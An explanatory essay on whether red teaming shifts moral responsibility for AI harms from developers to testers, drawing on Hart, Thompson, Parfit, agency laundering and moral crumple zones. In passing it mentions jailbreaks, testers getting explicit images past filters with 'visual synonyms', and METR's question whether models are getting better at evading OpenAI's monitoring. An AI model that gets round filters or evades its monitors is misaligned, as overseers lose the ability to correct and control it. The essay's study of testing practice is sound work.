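# Does Red Teaming Shift Moral Responsibility from AI Developers to Testers and Checklists?

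## What red teaming is and what responsibility means

Red teaming is structured adversarial testing in which people or other AI systems deliberately attack an AI system to find harmful behaviour or weaknesses. Testers often type requests to try to make a chatbot do something its makers meant to prevent, and record what worked. In *AI Red-Teaming is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, Friedler, Singh and colleagues describe the goal as finding the ways a system fails to work as intended and then finding fixes.

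Companies also publicize that experts attacked a model before its release, partly to earn trust. If the model then hurts someone, some of the responsibility may seem to shift from the company to the testers, or to the paperwork that records their search for dangers. Whether it does depends on who decides what during a test. It depends just as much on what "responsibility" means, because the word has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

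### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in the term to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US government, ran simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators played attackers against classified systems. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the Defense Department set up formal red team units, whose job included challenging the assumptions of its own planners.

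Majumdar and colleagues consider that last job central to red teaming and argue that AI companies mostly don't do it. A military red team could criticise a plan before anyone acted on it, but AI companies tend to test something they have already built. This matters for responsibility because a critic at the planning stage can still argue that the system should not be built, while someone who receives a nearly finished product can do little more than report how it breaks.

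AI developers took the term "red teaming" from cybersecurity, where a red team tries to break into a network or a building. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023) that attacking a language model may involve no hacking. Ordinary sentences can be enough to get a model past its restrictions, which is called a jailbreak.

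The US government's definition, in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), was wider still. It covered any organised attempt to uncover "flaws and vulnerabilities" by testing an AI system, often with the help of the system's developers. The flaws could be discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour or risks of misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* noted that this wording does not strictly require an adversarial attack. The definition also does not specify who must act on a flaw once someone has found it.

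The government has since rescinded the order, but *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal fault in AI, maintains that the testing the order endorsed remains the industry's standard of care, the level of caution a court would expect of a careful company. The US standards agency, NIST, still includes the order's opening definition in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*.

### One exercise from start to finish

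The developer is the company that trains a model and decides whether to release it. A tester is any person or organisation, inside or outside the company, that carries out red teaming. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how developers and testers work together. One of its cases, the speech feature of OpenAI's model GPT-4o, shows most of that process.

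The developer commissions the exercise, works out which dangers worry it most, and recruits people who know about them. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, according to *AI Red Teaming* (2023), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, which makes images, it was more concerned with misinformation and bias.

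The developer next scopes the exercise by choosing a threat model, a description of who might use the system to cause harm, how, and to whom. A later CSET survey of red-teaming tools compares this choice to that of a bank hiring people to break into its vault. A bank worried about burglars gives the team lockpicks and rope, while one worried about someone talking an employee into opening the door gives it personnel files. A team with the wrong equipment may leave the bank with a false sense of security.

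The developer also chooses which version of the model the testers see. An early version without safeguards gives evidence of the model's underlying capabilities, but it behaves differently from the product customers will get. Testing the live product shows what customers experience, but only once customers are already using it. In cybersecurity, the two sides also agree on formal rules of engagement before work starts. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) say these rules cover the scope, the red lines, legal protection for testers who act in good faith, and the timetable for disclosing and fixing what they find. They complain that AI red teams often work without such an agreement.

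Testers then attack the model. They may get open-ended instructions to explore or a fixed list of subjects to probe. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice, which no one had intended.

A finding is a specific failure or risk that a tester reports. OpenAI usually asks for findings in a set format that includes the prompt and the model's output, the type of problem, a severity rating, and notes on how the tester chose the rating. The developer's staff then have to decide what the finding means. Some outputs clearly break an existing policy, but when no policy covers an output, the staff must write a new one or change their view of how the model should behave.

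After red teaming finds a flaw, the developer may mitigate it. For GPT-4o, OpenAI built safeguards and automated checks that detect when the output departs from the preset voice. In an earlier DALL-E system, testers got sexually explicit images past the filters with "visual synonyms", and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. Sinha and colleagues describe the established division of labour in cybersecurity, where the red team demonstrates the flaw and argues fairly for its seriousness, and the host organisation works with the team to develop and carry out the fix. Late testing can undermine this arrangement. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming in organisations, found that testing is often "the last pass", when development is typically complete and any finding may mean expensive rework.

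Last comes the release decision: whether to make the model available, with or without added safeguards.

Red teaming overlaps with other kinds of checking. A benchmark evaluation scores a model on a fixed set of inputs, whereas a red teamer changes tactics according to how the model responds. Red teaming can also supply inputs for evaluations, as when OpenAI used testers' prompts as seeds for automated evaluations of DALL-E 3. An audit examines a system or organisation against stated criteria and ends in an opinion, which a red team need not give. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A red team's findings may be part of that evidence, but somebody else has to make the argument.

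### Who attacks and who decides

Some testers are the developer's own employees, who know the model best and can work on it early, when secrecy or legal worries keep others out. Some are contractors from firms that sell red teaming as a service. Others are invited specialists, such as the scientists who examined how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network*, an open call for such specialists, describes a shift from purely internal testing towards a group of outside experts. Outside evaluators are testing organisations that the developer neither owns nor governs. An invited expert working alone and an outside evaluator with its own staff may both count as "external", though they have very different means of pressing an unwelcome finding.

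The public also takes part in red teaming. At the hacker convention DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models. In *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023) report that college students and community advocates took part alongside security professionals over two and a half days. They welcomed the event but warned against relying on it too much, because red teaming finds flaws in order to improve existing plans and "is not a plan" itself.

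Some testers are programs that generate thousands of hostile prompts, with other AI models scoring the replies. The CSET survey examined 23 tools, 18 of which could run tests directly against a model. More than half of those 18 used an AI model to score the results, and none explicitly provided for human scoring. When software does both the attacking and the scoring, a failure may reach the developer as part of a percentage without anyone having looked at it.

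The developer's executives, not these testers, normally make the release decision. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, internal experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models, and colleagues comment on it, usually along with some trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any deployment plans that follow. The board of directors and a separate oversight trust learn of the decision afterwards. The company needs their explicit approval only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

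OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. According to its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats red teaming by human experts as one kind of additional evidence for a "holistic judgment" about how dangerous a model is. The company may ask outsiders for opinions, and it documents its own justification for accepting the remaining risk. The framework also names the legal entities responsible for compliance, one under California's frontier AI law and another, in Ireland, under the European Union's code of practice.

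On paper, the tester supplies evidence for a decision that the developer has the authority to make. This only partly settles who is responsible, because people mean more than the authority to decide when they call someone responsible.

### Five meanings of one word

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show that "responsible" has several senses. *Hart on Responsibility*, a study of his essays on the subject, begins with this story. The captain is responsible for the ship because it is his job to look after it. He may also be responsible for its loss, which is a different sense of the word. Hart distinguished four senses, including the mental capacity to understand and control what one does. A slightly different set of five is more useful for red teaming because it separates moral blame, public answerability and legal liability.

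- Causing a harm. A loose roof tile that falls on a pedestrian is responsible for the injury, though it would be absurd to reproach the tile.
- Having a duty to prevent a harm. A lifeguard on shift is responsible for the swimmers, even on a day when nobody gets into difficulty.
- Deserving blame, which is what moral responsibility for a harm amounts to. A driver who reads messages at the wheel and hits a cyclist deserves it.
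- Having to answer for a harm, or accountability. A minister must explain a prison escape to parliament, even if she had never heard of the prisoner.
- Being liable. A bakery pays for the fence that its delivery driver knocked down, however carefully it chose and trained the driver.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A company that publishes a long report on its testing has explained itself, but its accountability also depends on who can question the explanation and what they can do if it is a bad one.

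In red teaming, someone is often responsible in one of these senses but not in another. An outside evaluator that agrees to attack a model for two weeks takes on a duty to search competently and report honestly. If it reports a flaw and the developer releases the model anyway, the evaluator has done its duty and seems to deserve no blame. A contract might still make the evaluator pay part of a later claim, but that wouldn't change who behaved badly. Someone who says "the testers were responsible for safety" may mean only that testing was their job, while a listener may understand that the testers were to blame for the harm.

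### Three claims and a rival

Suppose a developer hires a firm to test a chatbot's medical answers. The firm works only in English and reports some problems, and the developer fixes most of them. In its announcement, the developer mentions that independent experts red-teamed the model. A month later, a user asks in Portuguese about combining two drugs, follows the answer and ends up in hospital.

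The first claim is that responsibility has been transferred from the developer to the firm. The firm's job was to find dangerous medical answers and it missed one, so it now carries blame that the developer would otherwise have carried. People can shift blame to a checklist in the same way, by saying only that the procedure failed. Nguyen and colleagues list scapegoating, the redirection of blame to convenient targets, among four recognised barriers to accountability for AI. But scapegoating only describes where people direct blame. For moral responsibility to transfer, the firm would have to deserve more blame and the developer less.

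The second claim is that responsibility is diluted. The firm chose its prompts, a manager at the developer limited the test to English, engineers patched what they could in the time they had, an executive approved the release, and perhaps a health website built the model into its own service. Everyone contributed a little, and no one's share looks large enough to justify serious blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar fragmentation along AI supply chains, where a risk may arise from the way several companies' technologies interact. It proposes allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, without reducing what the regulated user of the system already owes. Under this proposal, total responsibility can grow when more parties are involved, whereas the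 dilution claim depends on the total being fixed, so that each share shrinks as more people are involved.

The third claim is that the developer remains as responsible as before, but outsiders find this harder to see because a process appears to have made the choice. One name for this is agency laundering. Nguyen and colleagues use a related term, "accountability sinks", for systems such as a dense bureaucracy that absorb blame until no one can be identified as answerable. They also argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible because no actor is available to answer for the outcome. In the case they examined, an open-source AI agent was itself the only identifiable actor. Red teaming at a large developer does not fit that extreme well, since the company is known and its own documents name the officers who decide. Responsibility there would have to be concealed by less drastic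 means, such as a vague announcement, an unpublished scope, or a finding kept inside the company.

The claim that testing makes the developer more responsible contradicts all three. As the philosopher Sander Beckers summarises the common view, an agent is morally responsible for an outcome only if the agent's action caused it and the agent was aware in some form of the action's possible moral consequences. Red teaming gives the developer that awareness. Once a developer has a written finding that its chatbot gives dangerous drug advice, it can't plead ignorance. If it had never tested the chatbot's medical answers, it might have done so, though not very convincingly if any careful company would have tested them.

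The argument is strong for dangers that testers found and reported. It is much weaker for the Portuguese question, where the developer may honestly have taken a good result in English as a sign that the model was safe. Whether that belief was reasonable depends on what the developer knew about the test's limits, which it had set itself.

The rival claim can also be true when findings are concealed. A finding can increase the blame a developer deserves, but the extra blame has no practical effect if the public doesn't know about the finding. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for a company that commissions such tests, conclude that red teaming needs to be paired with thresholds set by outsiders and with "practices for accountability of discovered risks".

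## Whether moral responsibility can pass from developer to tester

Whether a developer deserves less blame for harm from a danger that a red team missed depends on what makes anyone blameworthy. Philosophers word the conditions differently, but most accounts include something like these four.

- Contribution: the agent did something, or failed to do something, that helped bring about the harm.
- Control: the agent could have done otherwise, and nobody forced the choice.
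- Knowledge: the agent knew about the danger or should have known.
- Role duty: the agent had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, either because of a job or because everyone has such a duty.

Contribution, control and knowledge match the criteria for individual responsibility in the political theorist Dennis Thompson's *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014). Thompson holds people responsible for what their actions or omissions cause, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham add role duty and count information as accessible if the agent could have obtained it under reasonable conditions, so a landlord who never inspects the boiler can't excuse a gas leak by saying he didn't know about it.

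An agent can meet all four conditions and still have acted well. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining blame as causation plus fault. A company that sells a useful medicine with a rare side effect and a clear warning may knowingly cause some harm without being at fault.

### One release told five ways

In the earlier example, a developer hires a firm to attack its chatbot's medical answers. After the release, a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks the chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen for her back. The chatbot says she can. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and a few days later she is in hospital.

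In the simplest version, the firm finds the flaw, rates it severe and sends the developer the exact question and answer. The developer releases the chatbot anyway because a fix would delay the launch. The developer deserves serious blame because it knew about the flaw, could have waited and had a duty to its users. The firm deserves no blame for the injury, but it commits a separate wrong if it later lets the developer advertise the chatbot as independently tested without mentioning the flaw.

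Now suppose the firm had agreed to try several hundred common drug combinations, skipped the blood thinners to save time, and told the developer it had finished the list. The firm is to blame, because it would have known about the flaw if it had done the work it promised. How much blame the developer deserves depends on what it could see. If the report looked thorough and the firm had a good record, the developer may deserve little or none. If the firm billed six hours for a job that should take weeks, the developer had good reason to ask questions, and both are to blame.

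The developer might instead have limited the test to English, and the woman might have asked her question in Portuguese. The firm did what it agreed to do. As long as its report stated the limit, it deserves little or no blame, though it should have spoken up if it knew that the chatbot was about to launch in Brazil. The developer can't say that experts found nothing wrong with the Portuguese answers, because no expert had looked at them. It chose the limit and then released the product to Portuguese speakers. Unless it had other good evidence about how the chatbot behaved in Portuguese, it caused its own ignorance and deserves blame.

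A testing firm that finds a flaw but leaves it out of the report, hoping for another contract, deserves more blame than one that carelessly misses it. It knew about the danger and deceived the developer, who could have removed it. Being deceived is usually a good excuse, so the developer may be blameless. The excuse is weaker if the developer had dropped its previous testing firm for reporting flaws, because it then helped create the incentive to hide them.

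Finally, if warfarin and ibuprofen were replaced with two new drugs whose interaction nobody had discovered, the chatbot's answer would agree with everything pharmacologists knew, and no test could have shown it was wrong. Neither the developer nor the firm would deserve blame for the woman's injury. The developer would still have to answer her questions and correct the chatbot once doctors discovered the interaction. If the developer had no way of hearing about such discoveries and the chatbot repeated the advice for another year, the later patients would have a complaint that she did not.

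Developers will be tempted to call many failures undiscoverable when their testers merely didn't discover them. Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that specific mistake, because competent officials should expect common patterns of fault and take precautions. By the same reasoning, a developer can predict that some dangerous answers will get past testing, even if it can't predict which ones.

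### Why blame is not a fixed sum

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that one person's responsibility for an outcome does not shrink merely because other people are responsible for it too. He rejected the idea that responsibility is a fixed total to be divided, so that a careless testing firm deserving 60 per cent of the blame would leave the developer with 40. On his view, a developer does not become less to blame merely because the tester it hired is also to blame.

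A year earlier, Derek Parfit had found a similar mistake in how people count the good they do, which he called the share-of-the-total view. In his example, rising floodwater threatens a hundred trapped miners, and a lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform. Four people are ready to do this. You could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If each rescuer gets an equal share of the total, joining counts as saving twenty lives, which beats ten. But the four would have saved all the miners without you, so if you join them, ten people die whom you could have saved.

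Dividing credit equally can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose you are one of only four people available, the lift needs all four, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the hundred miners is twenty-five, so it looks better to leave. But if you leave, the hundred miners die and you save only fifty people. Parfit concluded that you should count the difference your act makes. On this view, each of the four saves a hundred lives with the help of the others. It is not a problem that the credits add up to four hundred when only a hundred people were in danger.

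Parfit was writing about which acts do the most good, and blame also depends on things like knowledge and duty. But his point about counting applies to the case in which the firm skipped the blood thinners and the developer ignored the six-hour bill. The woman would have been safe if the firm had done its work or, assuming a question would have exposed the gap, if the developer had asked one. Each failure made the whole difference to her safety, so neither party is less responsible because the other also failed.

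Sometimes neither failure makes a difference by itself. Suppose the firm finds the flaw but never sends its report, and the manager who should read it has set up a filter that deletes the firm's emails. Each could say that behaving properly would have changed nothing. Parfit answers this kind of excuse by arguing that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm alone.

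One objection to Zimmerman's view is that someone who supplies half of a lethal dose contributes less to the death than someone who supplies all of it, and is therefore less responsible. If so, a developer whose mistake was harmful only in combination with the firm's might deserve somewhat less blame. But the reduction would come from the size of the developer's own contribution. If the firm had been careful and its scoring software had a fault that nobody could have detected, the developer's contribution would be just as partial, but there would be nobody else who could have received the missing blame.

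Responsibility for paying compensation can pass from one party to another. The woman's hospital bill is a fixed sum, so the developer does not have to pay any part that the firm covers. Tasks can also be transferred, as testing was when the firm accepted the job. These transfers may explain why people speak so readily of shifting responsibility. Experiments can show whether people blame a developer less once they hear about a tester's mistake, but neither the mistake nor people's reaction to it makes the developer's own conduct any better.

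### Many hands and three other barriers

Even if nobody's blame shrinks, outsiders may struggle to work out who deserves it. Thompson (1980) named this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He thought the usual solutions, hierarchical and collective responsibility, distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to look at what each official caused and willed, and at the excuses officials offer on each count.

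His later paper explains that blaming only the organisation is a problem because it either makes all its members equally blameworthy or excuses them all. "The developer" in the drug case may include an executive who knew about the flaw and an engineer who argued for a delay.

Red teaming clearly increases the number of people involved, but it is often possible to identify who made the release decision. At Anthropic, for example, two officers have the final say. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. It may be hopeless to ask which individual caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but easier to find out who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, asking who is responsible for a chatbot's medical advice may not lead to a useful answer, but asking who decided to test it only in English probably will.

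Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, go further and argue that it is hasty to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in principle when several people act jointly. Thompson still thinks that a disaster can be out of proportion to the faults of everyone involved. His remedy is to appoint overseers who answer for how the organisation works. This involves more people but gives them precise duties. He criticises the commission on the 11 September attacks for declining to assign individual blame, partly because this left reformers unable to tell which posts needed changing. A company that investigates the woman's injury and concludes only that "communication between teams was poor" would have the same problem.

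In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues later updated the list for machine learning.

Another barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as natural hazards that nobody can help. When red teaming finds a flaw, it works against this habit and rules out a plea of ignorance, but it can also encourage the habit. Cooper and colleagues imagine a cancer detector that is 94 per cent accurate, whose makers excuse each mistaken diagnosis as part of the expected error. If testers had measured dangerous drug advice in one answer out of a thousand, a developer could excuse the woman's bleeding in the same way. Even if that figure were accurate, somebody would still have decided that it was low enough.

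The third barrier is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum likened to blaming the bullet for a shooting. This doesn't describe blaming human testers very well, because a tester, unlike a bullet, can be careless or dishonest and can answer for it. It applies more directly to automated red teaming, where a developer might say that the scoring software passed the model, ignoring that people chose the software and the pass mark.

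Nissenbaum's last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products while using licences and terms of service to disclaim responsibility for harm. A company can have this combination without any red teaming, but a testing contract would extend it if the developer owned all the findings and kept the profits while the testing firm had to pay for any injuries.

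### Laundering a decision

A company can also avoid giving an account of itself when everyone knows who had the authority to decide. Rubel and colleagues tell the story of a university department head who wants to abolish phlogiston studies. She has the power to do it, but to avoid the anger of the phlogiston scholars she hands the matter to a committee of people who she knows want the subject gone. When the scholars complain, she replies that the committee decided. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, and define it by five conditions:

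1. An agent is morally responsible for some matter.
2. The agent gives another person, body or process a causal part in it.
3. The agent openly or implicitly presents that party's work as neutral, reliable or otherwise creditable.
4. This obscures how large a part the agent played.
5. As a result, the agent fails to account adequately for things for which it is responsible.

A developer that announces that independent experts red-teamed its model is responsible for the release, has given the experts a part in it, and has vouched for their work. None of this is wrong in itself, but it becomes laundering if the developer uses the announcement to hide its own choices, such as the limit to English, and then answers questions about the woman's injury by pointing to the experts. The developer can use the same experts without laundering responsibility if it publishes the limit, lists the flaws it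 left unfixed and explains why it went ahead.

Rubel and colleagues contrast the scheming department head with one who also expects the committee to abolish the subject, but who appoints it because she sincerely believes in democratic government. This second head has to explain to her colleagues only why she set up the committee, because she really did hand over the decision. Developers can't use this defence while their executives keep control of the release. They have to explain both why they released the model and why they had outsiders test it.

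Two practices at the ride-hailing company Uber show how small the difference can be between laundering and open encouragement. Uber's app reminded drivers that they were close to their own earnings targets, which openly encouraged them to keep working. It also urged them to work when it predicted "surge" prices. Rubel and colleagues consider only the surge messages to be laundering, because Uber presented something it had designed as a fact about the outside world. "We are not setting the price," said Travis Kalanick, then its chief executive. "The market is setting the price." A developer would be doing much the same if it decided what counted as safe and then said that testers had found its model safe.

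A developer can launder responsibility for releasing a model even if the model never hurts anyone. The developer does wrong by preventing people from asking for its real reasons for the release.

### The person nearest the crash

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to people who have little control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails, protecting the machine's reputation.

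Elish's main examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make serious mistakes, including shutting off pumps that were still supplying water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators relied on a reading from another tank that stayed full throughout.

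Two days before the accident, a worker doing a routine test left valves closed that should have been open, which cut off a backup water supply. Workers had orders to test the valves and record the tests in a way that cut corners and saved the managers time and money. The worker did make a mistake, but the managers had decided how carefully the valves would be tested.

AI testers with two weeks, partial access and no say over the release are in a similar position. Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it properly. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief quickly suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that an automatic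 braking system was switched off. If a chatbot's advice hurt someone and the developer's first statement stressed that outside experts had tested the chatbot, people might well blame those experts first.

In other respects testers don't fit the idea of a crumple zone well. Elish's typical victim is an operator who has to take over from a machine in an emergency, whereas a red team has usually finished before the product reaches the public. Blaming the testers also does little to protect the machine's reputation, because saying they missed a flaw concedes that there was one. And a testing firm that skipped its work or hid a finding isn't a crumple zone, because it deserves the blame.

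Elish also describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians who ran it were not blamed because, by the time the public heard about the overdoses, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Testers might get similar protection if investigators could find out who set the scope of the tests and who read the findings before early news coverage led the public to decide whom to blame.

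### When relying on an expert is an excuse

The best argument that hiring testers changes who is to blame starts from everyone's dependence on experts. Suppose the head of a school sees cracks in its roof but can't calculate whether it will hold. She hires a qualified engineer, gives him the plans and lets him take as long as he needs. He carelessly declares the roof safe, and it falls. She doesn't seem to be to blame, because she did what a careful person in her position would do. If she had ignored the cracks, she would have been to blame. Hiring the engineer therefore changed how much blame she deserves, and the engineer deserves a great deal.

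A developer's executives may know little about drug interactions. If they hire good pharmacists to test the model and believe what the pharmacists report, they have a valid excuse when the report turns out to be wrong.

Even so, the blame hasn't passed from the school head to the engineer. The head escapes blame because her belief was reasonable, whether or not anyone else is at fault. She would have the same excuse if the engineer had done everything right and the roof had a defect that no inspection could have revealed.

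The strength of the excuse depends on how reasonable the belief is. Developers often have much more influence over a test than the school head had over the engineer. They may pick the firm, the scope and the deadline, and each choice affects what they can reasonably believe afterwards.

Choosing the expert is harmless in itself, since anyone who hires an engineer does it, but the reason for the choice can invalidate the excuse. A developer that picked its firm because the others were stricter resembles the department head with her handpicked committee. Scope also matters because experts can vouch only for what they examined. An engineer's inspection of the east wing doesn't justify opening the west wing. A firm that asked for six weeks and got two may still do excellent work, but the developer knows that it had to leave things out. The developer therefore has to treat a clean report as weaker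 evidence that the model is safe.

The developer may also know things the firm does not, such as complaints about an earlier model or the results of its own tests. If it retrained the chatbot after the firm finished testing, it is relying on a report about a different version.

The pharmacists can estimate how often the chatbot's advice would injure someone, but they can't decide for the developer whether it is right to expose people to that danger in order to launch earlier. That is a moral judgment, and the executives who make it can't excuse a bad one by saying they lacked medical training.

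Relying on a testing firm can still reduce a developer's blame. The developer comes much closer to the position of the school head if it lets the firm choose its methods, gives it the time it asks for and pays it the same whatever it finds. If the firm then makes a mistake that no outsider could notice, the developer has a strong excuse. Somewhat oddly, a developer therefore deserves less blame for a failed test if it gave up more control over the test.

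### What testers owe

Testers should accept only work they are competent to do, search as carefully as they promised, and report every serious flaw they find, including those the developer would rather not hear about. They should also state what they did not test, where a busy executive will see it. This helps an honest developer avoid misunderstanding the results and makes it harder for a dishonest one to pretend it misunderstood them. If the scope is so narrow that a clean result would mislead the public, a testing firm should object, and it should decline the job if the developer plans to advertise the result without stating the limits. Employees who test their own company's models owe the same honesty, though they may have less freedom to refuse.

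Testers' duties are less clear once a developer has ignored a grave finding. They don't control the release, so they don't become responsible for it merely because they knew of the danger. They can usually take the finding to someone more senior, or refuse to let the developer use their name. Whether they should break a promise of confidentiality depends on how bad the danger is and whether anyone else could act on the warning. They should probably keep the promise if a chatbot sometimes gives poor gardening advice, but probably not if it helps people make nerve gas. Even then, a private warning to a government agency would be wiser than publishing the prompts.

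Testers may also have to answer to people who never hired them. Cooper and colleagues argue that people harmed by someone's blameworthy action are almost always entitled to demand an explanation. The testing firm's contract is with the developer, but if the firm left blood thinners out of its tests, the woman in hospital can reasonably ask it why. She would still have to ask the developer why it released the chatbot.

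## Who sets the test and what a clean result shows

Before testing begins, the developer has usually decided which harms matter, which version of the model to test, how much access to give and for how long, what the testers must keep secret, and whom to pay. Each decision limits what the testers can find, and so what they can fairly be held responsible for.

### Which harms count

At OpenAI, internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test. Ahmad and colleagues explain that staff know how the company developed the model and see the early evaluation results first. Outside experts can then refine or expand the list of tests. But a pharmacist, for example, can argue for more questions about drug interactions only if someone at OpenAI has thought to invite one.

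Deciding what to look for also means deciding what counts as harm. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, sorted 104 research papers by the kind of harm the researchers were trying to provoke. In 69 papers, it was a kind people disagree about, such as hate speech or violent images. Only 19 dealt purely with harms that no context would excuse, such as leaking private information. A developer can answer a tester's report of an offensive joke by saying the joke is acceptable, but it can't say that about a stranger's leaked phone number.

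Priorities have probably changed since then. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta described their outside tests to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of advanced technology, for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) report card. The tests focused on biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that deceive people or escape human control. None of the three listed everyday medical advice, though they may test it themselves.

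Sometimes the list of harms comes from outside the company. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. One of them, an invited expert, checked whether a government chatbot would produce any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a list. Government agencies and firms that monitor the internet had compiled the list. At a social media company, each member of a four-person team watched an assigned set of keywords, and the team discussed nothing beyond them. An engineer at an online retailer said the aim of such work was to be "the second least" compliant company in the industry rather than the least.

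Testers like these can vouch that a model avoided the listed words, but blaming them for dangerous drug advice given in polite language would be unfair. The interviews can't show how common keyword testing is, because the participants were few and young, and the researchers recruited some of them through others. China's content rules also differ greatly from those elsewhere. But testing narrows in the same way wherever a company treats a regulator's minimum as the whole job.

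Bug bounties, which pay members of the public for reporting flaws, do not always cover harmful answers from a model. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's programme excludes model behaviour and AI safety, and Meta's covers only privacy and security. So someone who got either company's chatbot to recommend a fatal dose would not be entitled to a reward.

### Which model, and how much of it

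No single version of a model shows testers everything. Ahmad and colleagues point out that an early version without safeguards may be less capable than the finished model because the company hasn't yet trained it to be helpful. A later version with safeguards may still lack the monitoring and account bans that protect the live product.

Developers also keep changing models after the tests. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety evaluations, and that the model card, the public summary of the model, didn't include them. The changes may well have been harmless, but only Google's staff could judge that, and they would be at fault if they were wrong.

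The institute also asked companies what was the deepest access they had given any outside evaluator. The possible answers ranged from the ordinary product, with its filters on, to reading and altering the model's internal workings. Google DeepMind had switched off the safety filters. OpenAI and Meta had given deeper access by providing a version without the training that teaches a model to refuse requests. None of the three had let outsiders retrain the model freely or work on its internals. All three limited the number of queries, though the limits were higher than for ordinary customers.

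*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside testers often have only "black-box" access, which means they can send prompts and read replies, and that even this is at the developer's discretion. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators with black-box access, little information and minimal time will probably find only the obvious vulnerabilities. The paper equates this level of access with the minimum under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

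Even with better access, testers can't answer some questions. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to the final model, a version without guardrails, and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before answering. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models were simply getting better at evading the company's monitoring. It concluded that no traditional pre-release test could determine this, because doing so requires deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

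### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises the story, and Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, whose headline quotes a tester then working on the models.

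Some earlier tests were also short. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises from the early years of chatbots. Two of them ran for six or seven months before release, but in some of the others, members of the public and paid crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did most of the compiling and miclchen spot-checked the results, so individual entries may contain errors.

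| Model | Outside evaluator | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
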